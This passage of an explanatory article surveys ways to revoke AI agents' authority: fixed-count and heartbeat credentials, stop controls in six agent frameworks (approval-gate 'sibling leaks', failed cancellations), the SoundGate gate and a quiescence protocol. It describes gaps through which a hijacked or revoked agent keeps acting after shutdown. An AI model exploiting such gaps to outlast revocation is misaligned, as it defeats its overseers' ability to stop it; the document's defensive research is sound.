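- Under a fixed count, each credential allows n actions. If the agent has already taken k of them when Ana revokes the permission, it has n − k left. It then needs a new credential, which the issuer refuses, so it can never take more than n.

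Parakhin simulated one agent that updates sales records at 100 actions per tick, and revoked its permission at the start. The other two columns apply the same formulas to a slower and a faster agent:

| Strategy | Settings | 1 action per tick | 100 per tick (simulated) | 200 per tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | d = 5 | 5 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Check on use | d = 1, c = 23 | 24 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| Expiry | T = 60 | 60 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
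| Fixed count | n = 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first three strategies limit how long the agent can act, so an agent that works twice as fast does twice as much in that time. A fixed count limits the number of actions, so a faster agent reaches the limit sooner but does no more in total.

The figure of 2,400 is based on a check taking one tick to return, but Parakhin's listed settings give a network delay of five ticks, which would raise the limit to 2,800. The simulated agent also worked at a constant speed, so all ten runs gave identical results. The runs confirm that the program follows the formulas but provide no evidence about real networks.

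A fixed count has no advantage with slow agents. In a second simulation, of a bank's payment system, ten agents each had a 50% chance of acting in any tick. The average number of unauthorised actions was 14.9 with push, 29.9 with expiry, 32.3 with a count of 60, and 35.3 with check on use. Expiry did well partly because the tokens had only 20 of their 120 ticks left at revocation.

The order changed again in a third simulation, where a detector automatically revoked agents' permissions when they suddenly sped up. Check on use allowed 10.8 actions, a fixed count allowed 16 and push allowed 108. But the simulation seems to have delayed pushed messages by ten ticks and checks by almost none, which may explain much of the difference between push and check on use.

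A count alone sets no time limit. An agent that acts once a day could use a 50-action credential for 50 days after Ana revoked it. Giving each credential an expiry time as well would be safer. The agent could then take at most n or v × T actions, whichever is smaller. Neither limit covers actions that a service has already accepted and queued, which Zhu and Wang treat as a separate problem.

### What a fixed count costs

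With a count of 50, the agent needs one extra check for every 50 actions, which adds 2% overhead. A count of 10 raises that to 10%. Parakhin thinks that with counts below five, the strategy would no longer have lower overhead than push.

Waiting can slow the agent much more than these percentages suggest. At 100 actions per tick, the agent uses up its 50 actions in half a tick. If it then pauses for a check that takes a full tick, it spends two thirds of its time waiting. It could request its next credential early, but it might then have nearly 100 unused actions when Ana revokes its permission. An issuer outage of even one tick would also leave it unable to work.

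A limit on actions also works only if they are counted reliably. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent counts its own actions and asks for a new credential when it reaches the limit. A hijacked agent could ignore the limit, so the payment service should keep the count. If three services accept the same credential and count separately, an agent with a limit of 50 actions can take 150.

The limit applies to each permission of each agent. Suppose the planning agent has 50 subagents with two permissions each, and every permission has a count of 50. After Ana revokes them all, the subagents can take up to 5,000 more actions between them. An agent that can create subagents freely can raise this total even though it can't exceed any individual limit. Parakhin's proof covers only the individual limits. To limit the whole group, the issuer would have to subtract each subagent's count from its parent's,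 as *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* does with budgets.

Parakhin also acknowledges that a hijacked agent could choose the most harmful actions available. Fifty database queries may do little harm, but fifty payments could empty the company account, so the count for payments should be much smaller, perhaps one.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

In these strategies, a permission normally continues until a message, a check or a limit ends it. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), an agent's credential instead works only while its parent, the agent that created it, keeps sending out short signed messages called heartbeats. Stopping the heartbeats revokes the agent's authority, so a revocation order doesn't have to reach the agent or the services it uses.

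Each agent has one pair of keys to prove its identity and another to sign heartbeats. In each pair, the private key makes signatures and the public key lets others check them. When the planning agent creates the purchasing agent, it derives the new agent's private identity key from one of its own secrets. It also issues a credential containing a code calculated from the planning agent's public heartbeat key and the purchasing agent's name. This ties the purchasing agent to one parent, so it can't use heartbeats from other agents.

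The parent then divides time into numbered periods of h seconds. In each period, it signs a message containing the current period number and sends the result to its subagents. With t as the time in seconds, the number is:

e = ⌊t / h⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. A heartbeat is about 168 bytes, and all of the parent's subagents can share one.

When the purchasing agent requests a payment, the payment service sends it a random number. The agent signs this number together with the latest heartbeat and returns the result with its credential. The number is new each time, so nobody can record the agent's response and reuse it.

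The service then makes four checks. The heartbeat must be recent enough, the parent's signature on it must be valid, the credential must name that parent, and the purchasing agent's own signature must be valid. If W is the maximum age of a heartbeat in seconds, the first check is:

current period − heartbeat's period ≤ W / h

The service needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. If the service loses its network connection to Ana, it will still refuse a revoked agent once the last heartbeat is too old.

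### Where the 40 seconds come from

Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, or three periods. Suppose the planning agent sends the heartbeat for period 0 as the period begins, and Ana shuts the agent down a moment later. The payment service accepts this heartbeat through period 3 and refuses it from the start of period 4, 40 seconds after the shutdown. If Ana had acted at the end of period 0, the purchasing agent would have lost access after 30 seconds.

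The general limit is:

delay ≤ W + h + ε

Here ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. If the service's clock is up to five seconds slow, the limit rises to 45 seconds. With the recommended settings and accurate clocks, the longest delay Deochake measured was 39.2 seconds.

Deochake calls this a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but that figure is based on tokens that last an hour. The improvement over certificates that last five minutes is 7.5-fold. Such certificates also require frequent contact with their issuer, whereas heartbeats only need to travel from the parent to its subagents.

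The limit also restricts time, not the number of actions, so Parakhin's point about speed still holds. At 100 actions a second, an agent could take 4,000 actions in 40 seconds. It would be useful for the payment service to count actions as well.

### What the tests found

In one test, five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, kept calling tools after Deochake shut down the agent that coordinated them. With one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 more calls in about 45 seconds, and their tokens would have worked for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that, which was within the test's 20-second limit.

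A larger test used 49 agents on four levels, with one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake stopped the root, all 48 others lost access within the 20-second limit. The slowest coordinator and the slowest worker each lost access after 16.0 seconds, and the slowest sub-worker after 15.4 seconds.

Delays therefore didn't add up from one level to the next. But Deochake's checking procedure tests only the heartbeat of an agent's immediate parent. If services did only that, a coordinator could keep signing heartbeats for its workers after the root had stopped, and the workers would keep their access. To prevent this, services have to check a heartbeat from every level above the agent. Deochake does say that the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the hierarchy.

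One result exceeded its limit of 8 seconds. In a three-level hierarchy, an agent two levels below the root lost access after 8.16 seconds. Deochake counts this as a pass. The difference is too small to matter in practice, though it suggests leaving a margin when choosing the settings. Deochake also tested agents under adversarial input, and services refused all their requests once the heartbeats had expired.

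The scheme adds little overhead. Creating and checking a proof took about a quarter of a millisecond, and heartbeats made agents' typical tasks take 0.71% longer. Checking took as long with 10 agents as with 10,000. For 1,000 agents, heartbeats would use about 16 kilobytes of network traffic a second. Deochake ran the tests on a single computer with simulated network faults, so the results are weak evidence of how reliably heartbeats would travel between data centres.

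### What the guarantee assumes

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) says the scheme provides cascading revocation "under its timing and key assumptions". The timing assumptions require the parent and the services to have synchronised clocks. Ordinary internet time services keep computers within about a tenth of a second of each other, which makes almost no difference to a 40-second limit. But a service whose clock falls far behind will accept old heartbeats, so somebody who could keep setting the clock back could keep a revoked agent active. A clock that runs ahead is safer, because it only makes the service refuse heartbeats too soon.

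The parent's private heartbeat key must also stay secret. An attacker who copies it can sign new heartbeats indefinitely, and the only remedy is to tell every service to stop trusting the key. That requires the network contact that the scheme is meant to avoid. Deochake therefore keeps the key in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can use the key without revealing it.

An enclave prevents the signing key from being copied but not necessarily from being misused. If a malicious document takes control of the planning agent, the agent may still be able to request signatures from the enclave, so Ana has to be able to stop the signing herself. Ending the planning agent's process may not be enough, because many systems automatically restart programs that stop. The restarted agent would send new heartbeats, and its subagents would regain access without any human's approval. Ana's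 order should therefore disable the key, and only a human should be able to enable it again.

Deochake gives the total exposure as the time until someone notices that something is wrong plus the time until the credentials stop working. If Ana takes an hour to notice, replacing five-minute certificates with heartbeats reduces the total only from 65 minutes to just under 61, so better monitoring would help her much more.

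*Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes acting before anyone revokes a credential. It examines whether the system should immediately restrict an agent whose credential is still valid when an agent above it has shown signs of trouble. For example, if the planning agent began sending strange instructions, the payment service could refuse large payments from the purchasing agent while Ana investigated. This could shorten the exposure considerably, but false alarms would interrupt legitimate work.

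### Stopping one agent or one permission

Heartbeats work best for stopping a whole branch. In Deochake's scheme, the purchasing agent's parent stops it alone by not sending it heartbeats. But every subagent of that parent can use the same heartbeat, so the purchasing agent could continue by getting a copy from the data agent, especially in the version of the scheme where agents forward heartbeats to one another. A separate heartbeat for each subagent would prevent this but require more signatures.

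Stopping the heartbeats also ends every permission a credential grants. To meet the rule that somebody must be able to withdraw any single permission, the system would need a separate credential for each permission or a service that can block one permission by other means.

The scheme gives every agent a single parent, so the data agent would need one credential for the planning agent's work and another for Ben's, each with its own source of heartbeats. It would also have to use the right credential for each request.

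### When an outage looks like a revocation

The main objection to heartbeats is that they fail closed. If the planning agent's computer crashes, its heartbeats stop, and within 40 seconds services refuse every agent below it. This happens even though nobody has revoked anything, because services can't distinguish a crash from a deliberate shutdown. An hour's interruption is only a nuisance for Ana's furniture, but it could spoil the stock if the agents were running a warehouse's refrigeration. Deochake concedes that such a freeze is unacceptable for critical work and offers three ways to reduce the risk.

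The parent can sign heartbeats for future periods so that its subagents have a reserve, and it can send each heartbeat by more than one route. Services can allow a grace period beyond the maximum age.

In simulations with 100 subagents, the basic scheme refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts when the network lost 10% of heartbeats. Either keeping a reserve of three heartbeats or sending each heartbeat by two routes cut this to 0.01%. The simulations lost heartbeats independently of one another, so they did not test a crash, which stops all heartbeats at once.

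Of the three measures, only using several routes reduces wrongful refusals "without weakening safety", though Deochake writes that all three do. If the subagents hold heartbeats for the next three periods when Ana shuts the planning agent down, they can use the last of them for up to 70 seconds after her order, instead of 40. A grace period of three periods has the same effect. Deochake points out that one can still revoke the key behind a reserve of heartbeats, but the services then have to receive that order over the network.

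No choice of settings avoids this trade-off. If a service can't distinguish a crash from a revocation, a revoked agent can keep acting for as long as the service tolerates an outage. Extra routes don't help when the parent has crashed. A second computer could take over the heartbeats, but Ana would then have to stop both.

Deochake argues for failing closed because a rogue agent can do irreversible harm, and says that OAuth introspection, unlike heartbeats, fails open when the authorisation server is unreachable. Richer's standard leaves the service to decide what happens in that case, so an operator can make introspection fail closed too. An outage at the authorisation server would then stop every agent that depends on it, while the loss of one parent's heartbeats stops only the agents below that parent.

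The best arrangement probably combines heartbeats with direct revocation messages to the services, using something like the Shared Signals Framework. Suppose a message normally arrives within a second and services accept heartbeats for ten minutes. Ana's order would then usually take effect within a second, and the agents could keep working through a crash of several minutes. A revoked agent could keep acting for the full ten minutes only if the message failed to arrive. An attacker might block the message, so ten minutes is too long for permissions that would let an agent do serious damage quickly. Each service applies the age limit itself, so the payment service could accept heartbeats for 30 seconds while the supplier database accepted the same ones for ten minutes.

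## What stop controls did in six agent frameworks

When Ana wants to stop her agents, she will probably press a stop button in the agent framework, the software library that runs an agent's steps and calls its tools, before she tries revoking tokens. Frameworks offer three kinds of stop control. An approval gate pauses a run (one execution of an agent's task) until a person approves or rejects a sensitive action. Cancellation ends a run on request, and a timeout ends it after a set period. None of these withdraws a permission, but people rely on them to stop actions.

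*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested stop controls in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph 1.2.7, LlamaIndex Workflows (core package 0.14.23), Microsoft Agent Framework (core package 1.10.0), OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7, CrewAI 1.15.1, and LangGraph.js 1.4.7, the JavaScript version of LangGraph. In each framework, at least one action took place after a control should have stopped it.

### Four promises

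Khan tested the frameworks against four promises:

- While a run waits for approval, no action that the approval covers takes place.
- A rejected action never happens.
- Each action happens at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- Once the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action counts as happening when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when it hands an e-mail over for delivery.

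No framework formally makes these promises. Khan infers them from the controls' names and documentation. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, writes that its interrupts "pause graph execution at specific points", where the graph is the whole workflow. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". A developer could easily conclude that everything in the run stops.

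### Small programs without a language model

Khan tested the controls without a language model because they belong to the framework and a model would have made the results vary from run to run. Each test was a very small program with one control and a harmless stand-in for a real action. The stand-in wrote a line to a log when the real action would have become irreversible. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation, so each test had a yes-or-no result, and every result was the same in at least three computing environments. Such tests can show that a failure is possible and what causes it, but not how often it happens.

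### An e-mail and a payment

Many frameworks run independent actions together to save time. Suppose the purchasing agent decides in a single step to pay a supplier a €300 deposit and to e-mail the supplier that the deposit is on its way. Ana requires approval for payments but not for e-mails.

1. The framework starts both actions.
2. The payment reaches the approval gate and waits.
3. The e-mail has no gate of its own, so the agent sends it.
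4. The step ends, and the framework tells Ana that the run is waiting for her.
5. Ana rejects the payment.

The agent never pays the deposit, but the supplier has already read an e-mail saying it is coming. Ana could not have prevented this by answering faster, because the e-mail went out before the framework prompted her.

Khan calls this a sibling leak and found it in every framework tested with an approval gate. To check that the small programs weren't a special case, Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one gate and up to three actions. All 577 actions that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 actions after the gate on its own branch.

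LangGraph's gate therefore held back the action behind it and everything in later steps, but not actions running in parallel with it. This leak is narrower than some of Khan's descriptions suggest. Khan writes that someone who requires approval before a refund expects the refund to wait, and in the random workflows an action placed behind the gate did wait. Ana could avoid the leak by making the e-mail depend on the payment's result.

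### Actions that happen twice or too late

When a LangGraph run resumes after an approval, it restarts the interrupted node, a unit of the workflow, from the beginning. If a node e-mails the supplier and then asks for approval, the supplier gets the e-mail again when Ana approves. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's recorded completed work and did not repeat it.

Cancellation often failed because Python programs hand slow work to a separate thread, which the framework can't interrupt. All five Python frameworks reported the run as cancelled, but the thread then finished the action anyway. When Khan wrote the tool as asynchronous code, which regularly hands control back to the framework, cancellation worked in the three frameworks tested this way. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code kept running after it was cancelled. So whether Ana's cancel button works can depend on a programming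 detail she can't see.

The frameworks differed most on timeouts. OpenAI's framework stopped asynchronous tools in time and didn't allow timeouts on tools it couldn't interrupt, which is sensible because those timeouts wouldn't have worked. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the action still took effect. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout of their own for a run, so Khan used Python's timeout instead.

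| Framework | Action beside an approval gate | Completed action after resuming | Action in progress at cancellation | Action in progress at timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Happens during the pause | Happens again | Takes effect later | Takes effect later |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Happens during the pause | Not repeated | Takes effect later | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Happens during the pause | Not repeated | Takes effect later | Takes effect later |
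| OpenAI Agents SDK | Happens during the pause | Not repeated | Takes effect later | Stopped, or timeout refused at setup |
| CrewAI | Not tested | Not tested | Takes effect later | Takes effect before the timeout is reported |
| LangGraph.js | Happens during the pause | Happens again | Takes effect later | Takes effect later |

For the Python frameworks, the cancellation column describes tools running on a separate thread.

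Khan left CrewAI out of the approval test because its human-input feature asks for feedback only after a tool has run. But CrewAI's documentation lists a "Human Approval Gate" among the uses of its tool hooks, which are pieces of code that run before or after each tool call. It also describes a function that collects a person's answer from the terminal as "useful for approval gates". Developers can apparently build a gate from these parts, but Khan didn't test whether such a gate would leak.

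Khan also tested Temporal, a durable-execution engine that records each completed step so that a workflow can recover from a crash. Temporal did not repeat completed actions, but an action in a branch parallel to an approval request still happened during the wait. Work could also take effect after a cancellation or timeout. Khan doesn't count these as broken promises, because Temporal's documentation never implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

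### How often models trigger the leak

A sibling leak requires a plan that puts two actions in the same step. Khan gave models ten tasks, 100 times each, with one sensitive tool and two harmless lookup tools. The test counted how often a model called the sensitive tool together with a lookup:

| Model | Share of classifiable runs that called the sensitive tool | Highest share on one task |
|---|---|---|
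| GPT-4o | 14% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 0% |

The way Khan reached a model also affected the result. Llama almost never combined the calls when it was reached through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models. It didn't combine two harmless lookups either, so caution about the sensitive tool can't explain why it kept the calls separate. The 8% comes from a different provider running the same model.

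Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and ran three of the tasks most likely to trigger the leak, each 100 times per model. An action happened during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. The leak followed whenever a model produced the triggering plan. GPT-4o gave similar results with LlamaIndex (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

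Khan's test workflow put the approval request on one branch and the sensitive action on another, so the 215 leaks don't mean that 18% of payments would escape their own approval gates. LangChain's documentation also describes putting the request inside the tool that performs the action. Judging by the random workflows, the sensitive action would then wait, and only the lookups beside it would run. The live test shows that real models can trigger the leak when the request and the action are on separate branches, but it doesn't measure how many developers use that layout.

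Ordinary tasks seem to trigger the leak much less often. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines. The models called tools in 431 turns, 71 of which included a sensitive action. None of those 71 also included a lookup. The models usually grouped their lookups in one turn and then acted one step at a time, although GPT-4o took several sensitive actions together in 9 of the 52 turns in which it took any.

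Whether a model's plan triggers the leak depends heavily on the type of task. Khan wrote five tasks that each needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues. GPT-4o performed both actions in the same turn in all 500 runs. The deposit and the e-mail are this kind of task, and many others may be too, since the reference solutions to 60 of 165 τ-bench tasks require at least two sensitive actions. Hostile text in an agent's input can also lead models to produce plans that trigger the leak.

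To find evidence from real users, Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 incidents involving LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. In six, a run repeated work after it resumed, and in two, a run continued after it was cancelled. In the other five, the framework mishandled the answers to several simultaneous approval requests. None of those five users reported that an action had gone ahead while they were deciding.

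The incidents confirm that repeated work and failed cancellations happen outside the laboratory, but they don't confirm that the sibling leak does. Such leaks may go unreported because people don't notice them or blame the tool. The 13 reports can't show how often stop controls fail in working businesses, because nobody knows how many runs took place without a problem. The experiments don't measure this either.

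### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that each tool must query before it acts. The tool acts only if SoundGate returns "release". The framework can still start actions at the wrong time, but they can't take effect until SoundGate releases them.

Each request names the run and includes a key that identifies the action. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

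1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

A thread that survives a cancellation can keep computing, but SoundGate blocks its action under the first rule. The second rule prevents repeated e-mails if the key stays the same when the framework repeats an action, as a key based on an order number would. If the framework generated a new key each time, SoundGate would treat the repeat as a new action.

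SoundGate reliably enforces approval requirements, but someone still has to choose the right actions to mark for approval. If Ana marks only the payment, SoundGate holds the payment and releases the e-mail. To hold both, she has to mark both, and then decide on each.

None of the 1,200 live runs leaked when SoundGate was in place and the sensitive actions were marked. SoundGate also blocked the other violations Khan had found in the six frameworks. To check that it didn't obstruct legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench episodes with immediate approval, and SoundGate released all 20 sensitive actions.

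### What the verification covers

Khan checked SoundGate's decision rules mathematically, using a simplified model of the program. One tool proved that the rules meet the guarantees when requests arrive one at a time. Another checked every possible order of simultaneous requests in small cases, the largest with about 75 million states. A third showed that the main safety conditions hold for any number of runs and actions.

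These proofs apply directly only to the model, not to the program people would install. Khan gave both the same 12 million random operations, and their answers never differed. Another tool checked how the real code handled a few cases of simultaneous requests. These tests are strong evidence, but not proof, that the installed program always follows the model.

Khan also found and fixed two faults that ordinary testing had missed. In the more serious one, an agent could repeat its request for an action that was on hold and mark it as not needing approval. SoundGate would then release the action, and a later approval could release it a second time.

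### What each check costs

If SoundGate keeps its records only in memory, a check typically takes about 53 microseconds. Saving each decision to disk first raises this to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, but is safer because the record of which runs people have cancelled survives a crash. With 128 clients sending requests at once, SoundGate handled about 12,000 requests a second. In the τ-bench test, a check and its approval together took a median of 1.1 milliseconds, in episodes lasting more than half a minute.

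Connecting a Python tool to SoundGate takes only 22 lines of code, but in a large system, finding every tool that needs this code is much more work.

### Every action has to pass through the gate

SoundGate's guarantees hold only if every action that matters passes through it, which security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect a payment tool, that tool can make payments without approval, and the proofs don't cover those payments.

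Khan offers a program that searches code for such omissions, but it can miss tools that are called indirectly. A stronger method uses the operating system to block every network connection from the agent's tools except the one to SoundGate. A forgotten payment tool then returns an error instead of making a payment. Khan tested this with all five Python frameworks on Linux. Tools can also act through files or shared memory, which need their own restrictions. Khan demonstrated those separately.

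Blocking the network also blocks approved payments, which have to reach the payment service. This problem didn't arise in Khan's tests because they used harmless local actions. A trusted intermediary could solve it by making the payment and keeping the credential, as in the designs where agents never hold a reusable one. A forgotten tool would then have neither a network connection nor a credential.

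SoundGate can also require each human decision to carry a code made with a secret key, so that an agent without the key can't approve its own payment. Tools must refuse to act if SoundGate is unreachable, so its failure would stop every action that depends on it. Deochake's heartbeats have the same disadvantage. Khan ran three copies of SoundGate on one computer and killed the main one, and another copy took over within two seconds. The test didn't cover a failure of the computer itself.

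Even with complete mediation, SoundGate doesn't fully revoke an agent's permissions. It cancels only a single run, so the purchasing agent could start a new run tomorrow and pay under the same permission. SoundGate also can't recall an action it has released, such as the €900 payment that Ana's payment service has already accepted, and it doesn't certify that agents at other companies have stopped.

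### Defects or design choices?

Khan calls the problem a mismatch between what people expect and what they get, and leaves the frameworks' developers to say which behaviours are mistakes. In LangGraph, repetition after a pause is clearly a design choice. LangChain says in its documentation that the node restarts, and advises developers to put actions after the approval request or make them safe to repeat. A respondent in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a discussion on LangChain's forum, calls the behaviour intentional.

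Some other frameworks openly let parallel actions continue. In Strands Agents, the rule for approval requests made inside a tool is "All tools running concurrently will execute", but developers can also pause the whole batch before any tool runs. Agno runs the tools that don't need confirmation and pauses only for those that do. Letting actions continue is reasonable for lookups, which would otherwise wait for hours if Ana were asleep. The danger comes from documentation that describes the whole run as paused when some actions are continuing.

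Frameworks also have good reasons not to stop a program by force. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, lets agents stop only at chosen checkpoints, because a forced stop can leave shared data half changed. In *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, CxyZyr asked how to stop a LangGraph run at any moment. The person who replied warned that cancelling in the middle of a node risks losing work, and knew of no official way to force a stop. These risks don't justify telling Ana too early that a run has stopped, because a framework can wait to report the stop until no action is still in progress.

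Khan argues that when one parallel branch needs approval, a framework has three options: make every action in the step wait, let some of them through, or check each one separately at the moment it would take effect. LangChain seems to have chosen the first for a ready-made approval component that Khan didn't test. A design note in the component's code says that no tools can run until a person has answered all the requests, which could delay slow tools that need no approval. The reference page for the JavaScript version, LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, is less clear, because it says that the component acts before any tools run but also that tools without an approval requirement "execute immediately".

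### Changes since the tests

By late November 2026, LangGraph had reached at least version 1.2.12. Its documentation still described nodes as restarting after a pause and still didn't cover what happens to actions running alongside an approval request. The approval component had gained an option to request approval for each call separately instead of once per turn. Khan also reports that LangGraph's developers had fixed several faults in how it handled simultaneous approvals, but that a request for a general solution remained open.

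OpenAI's guide still described the whole run as pausing. For cybersecurity work, it also recommended setting independent limits on file and network access and refusing actions when a reviewer is unavailable, which is close to Khan's approach. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* explains how to require approval for a tool but not what happens to other tools called at the same time.

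No one can tell from the documentation whether the sibling leak remains in the newer versions. Khan's test programs don't need a language model, so a company could run them on the version it uses and again after each update.

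## Proving that revoked authority can no longer act

When Ana stops her agents, her system will eventually report that the revocation is complete. That report could be false even if every step so far has succeeded, because some of the work may have moved to services that neither her stop button nor Khan's gate covers. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for deciding when the report would be true, a condition they call root-scoped quiescence. Authority from one root, here Ana, can then no longer cause any new effect at any service on an agreed list, while Ben's work can continue.

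### Three successful steps and a late payment

In Zhu and Wang's counterexample, a message remains in the queue after a shutdown. The same could happen in Ana's office. Suppose the purchasing agent has reserved €900 with the payment service and queued a message asking a worker at another company to complete the payment tonight. Ana orders a stop. The other company acknowledges the cancellation, the authorisation server revokes the purchasing agent's token, and the agent's process ends.

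All three steps have worked, but the message is still in the queue. If the worker has its own credential and the payment service doesn't check whether Ana's authority is still valid, the €900 will leave the account tonight. Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but it would also stop its work for other people.

No one can refuse the payment after its commitment point, the final decision needed for it to go ahead. Here the service has only reserved the money, so it could still refuse the payment tonight. In Ana's original case, the €900 payment had already passed that point, so withdrawing the permission can't stop it.

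### What cancelling a task guarantees

In the Model Context Protocol, a server can answer a slow request with a task number, and the agent collects the result later. *Tasks*, a draft extension to the protocol, requires the server to acknowledge a request to cancel, but the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement and may end as "completed".

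The agent's side may delete all its data about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, so Ana's system could lose the task number it needs to find out what happened. The server may also mark a task as "failed" once its time limit has passed, whether or not the work has ended.

Similarly, under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the server attempts to cancel the task, but "success is not guaranteed". The task may already have finished, or the server may not support cancellation at that stage. The reply includes the task's updated state, which is more useful than the Model Context Protocol's empty acknowledgement. But the specification lets agents cooperate without revealing their internal state or tools, so Ana's system may not be able to see whether the other agent has passed the work on.

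### From Ana's order to a verdict

Zhu and Wang's protocol gives each grant an epoch, a number that identifies one generation of a root's authority. Suppose Ana is a root whose current epoch is 4. When she orders a stop, a central ledger ends epoch 4 and moves her to epoch 5. In the same step, it freezes a list of every service, agent host and message channel that her authority can reach, and a list of every message that agents have sent between services under epoch 4. Epoch 5 starts with no permissions, so Ana must make new grants before any agent can work for her again.

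From then on, nobody can create, pass on or widen a permission under epoch 4, because the ledger checks the epoch each time. But the purchasing agent still has the permission it received earlier, and can use it if it reaches the payment service before news of Ana's order does.

Each service therefore sets a barrier, an entry in its own log after which it refuses everything under epoch 4. The payment service's log might look like this:

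| Entry | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | The agent submits a €900 payment before Ana's order | Accepted |
| 42 | The agent submits a €120 payment after Ana's order, before the service hears of it | Accepted |
| 43 | The service learns of the order and sets the barrier | Epoch 4 ends here |
| 44 | The agent submits a €300 payment | Refused |

Only the order of entries in this log matters, so the service doesn't need to compare its clock with the ledger's. Once the barrier is in place, the service signs a receipt for each of the two accepted payments. The receipt records what the service accepted, on whose authority, and that it did so before the barrier. The service must also confirm that nobody can use an accepted payment to justify another one.

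The protocol can therefore certify that Ana's old authority has ended even though €1,020 will leave her account tonight. A truthful message would tell her that her agents can make no new payments, but two earlier ones will still go through. If executing a payment counts as "using" a permission, the revocation has failed for those two. To prevent that, the service would have to check the permission again before sending the money, which would move the commitment point to tonight.

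Messages in transit need separate treatment. Suppose the planning agent's host sends a request to the data agent's host and then finds that it has nothing left to send. The data agent's host checks just before the request arrives and finds nothing either. Both reports are accurate, but together they miss the request. The protocol therefore gives every message a unique identifier and allows it to end in one of three ways: the receiving service accepts it into work that it reports on, a barrier refuses it, or it expires under a deadline that a service enforces. Three sets of identifiers must then match exactly:

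messages sent = messages on the frozen list = messages with a recorded ending

Counting the messages would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would still give the right total. The ledger also has to record every handoff under Ana's authority, including those between companies she has never dealt with, which may be the hardest part to put into practice.

Finally, each service signs a statement that identifies Ana's order and lists the service's barrier, its receipts, its messages, and anything it could not establish. The statement covers the service's log up to a stated entry, so nobody can repair it with a later one. A separate program combines the statements into one of three verdicts:

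| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent, or "stopped" | Every listed service has shown that nothing new can happen under epoch 4 | All barriers are in place and every message has ended |
| Not quiescent, or "not stopped" | There is evidence that something is still live | The data agent has an open task under epoch 4 |
| Indeterminate, or "cannot tell" | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | A supplier's ordering service has not answered |

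A single live item makes the verdict "not stopped", even if other services haven't answered. Ana then knows what to deal with first.

### Why waiting does not help

Suppose the supplier's ordering service has been silent for an hour. It may have lost power with nothing left to do, or with an order in its queue that it will process when the power returns. Ana's system can't distinguish the two cases. If it changed "cannot tell" to "stopped" after an hour, it would be guessing, and anyone able to cut the connection could make it falsely report that the service had stopped. Zhu and Wang also forbid the change after repeated failed attempts, on a majority vote, or because an agent says it has stopped.

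Elapsed time is evidence only if something ends when the time runs out. Deochake's heartbeats meet this condition, so Ana can rely on their time limit even if nobody answers her, though she still has to account separately for work the service accepted earlier. By contrast, nothing at the supplier's service ended when her hour was up.

Under this rule, Ana may never get a definite answer. The verdict stays at "cannot tell" permanently if the network never recovers or if a service signs two contradictory statements about the same shutdown. Meanwhile, she can limit the damage, for example by asking her bank to block payments to that supplier. A useful display would show which service has not responded and what it might still do, because people would soon learn to ignore a bare "cannot tell".

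### Services that nobody can certify

Some services will never provide enough evidence that revoked authority can no longer act, however long Ana waits. Zhu and Wang call a service opaque if it offers neither a complete list of its pending work nor a barrier that would make that work harmless. They prove that no method can give a correct and definite answer about such a service in every case.

The proof uses two possible worlds. In the first, the opaque service has nothing left to do for Ana. In the second, it has one delayed task that can still place an order in her name. Everything Ana's system can observe is the same in both, so it must give the same answer. If it answers "stopped", it is wrong in the second world. If it never answers "stopped", it fails to recognise that everything has stopped in the first. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the probabilities would be the same in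 both worlds.

Solving the problem therefore requires a better service, such as one that sets barriers or enforces expiry dates, rather than a better algorithm. A server that offers only the cancellation request in the Model Context Protocol or Agent2Agent is opaque in this sense. If Ana wants to be sure of a definite answer later, her system has to refuse to delegate to such services.

### Moving shared work to Ben's authority

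*VERA* can determine that the data agent keeps its database permission because of Ben's grant, but the agent may be in the middle of a task for Ana. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore records whose authority each task is using. If Ana stops everything while the agent is halfway through a supplier search under her authority, the search can't continue merely because Ben could have authorised it.

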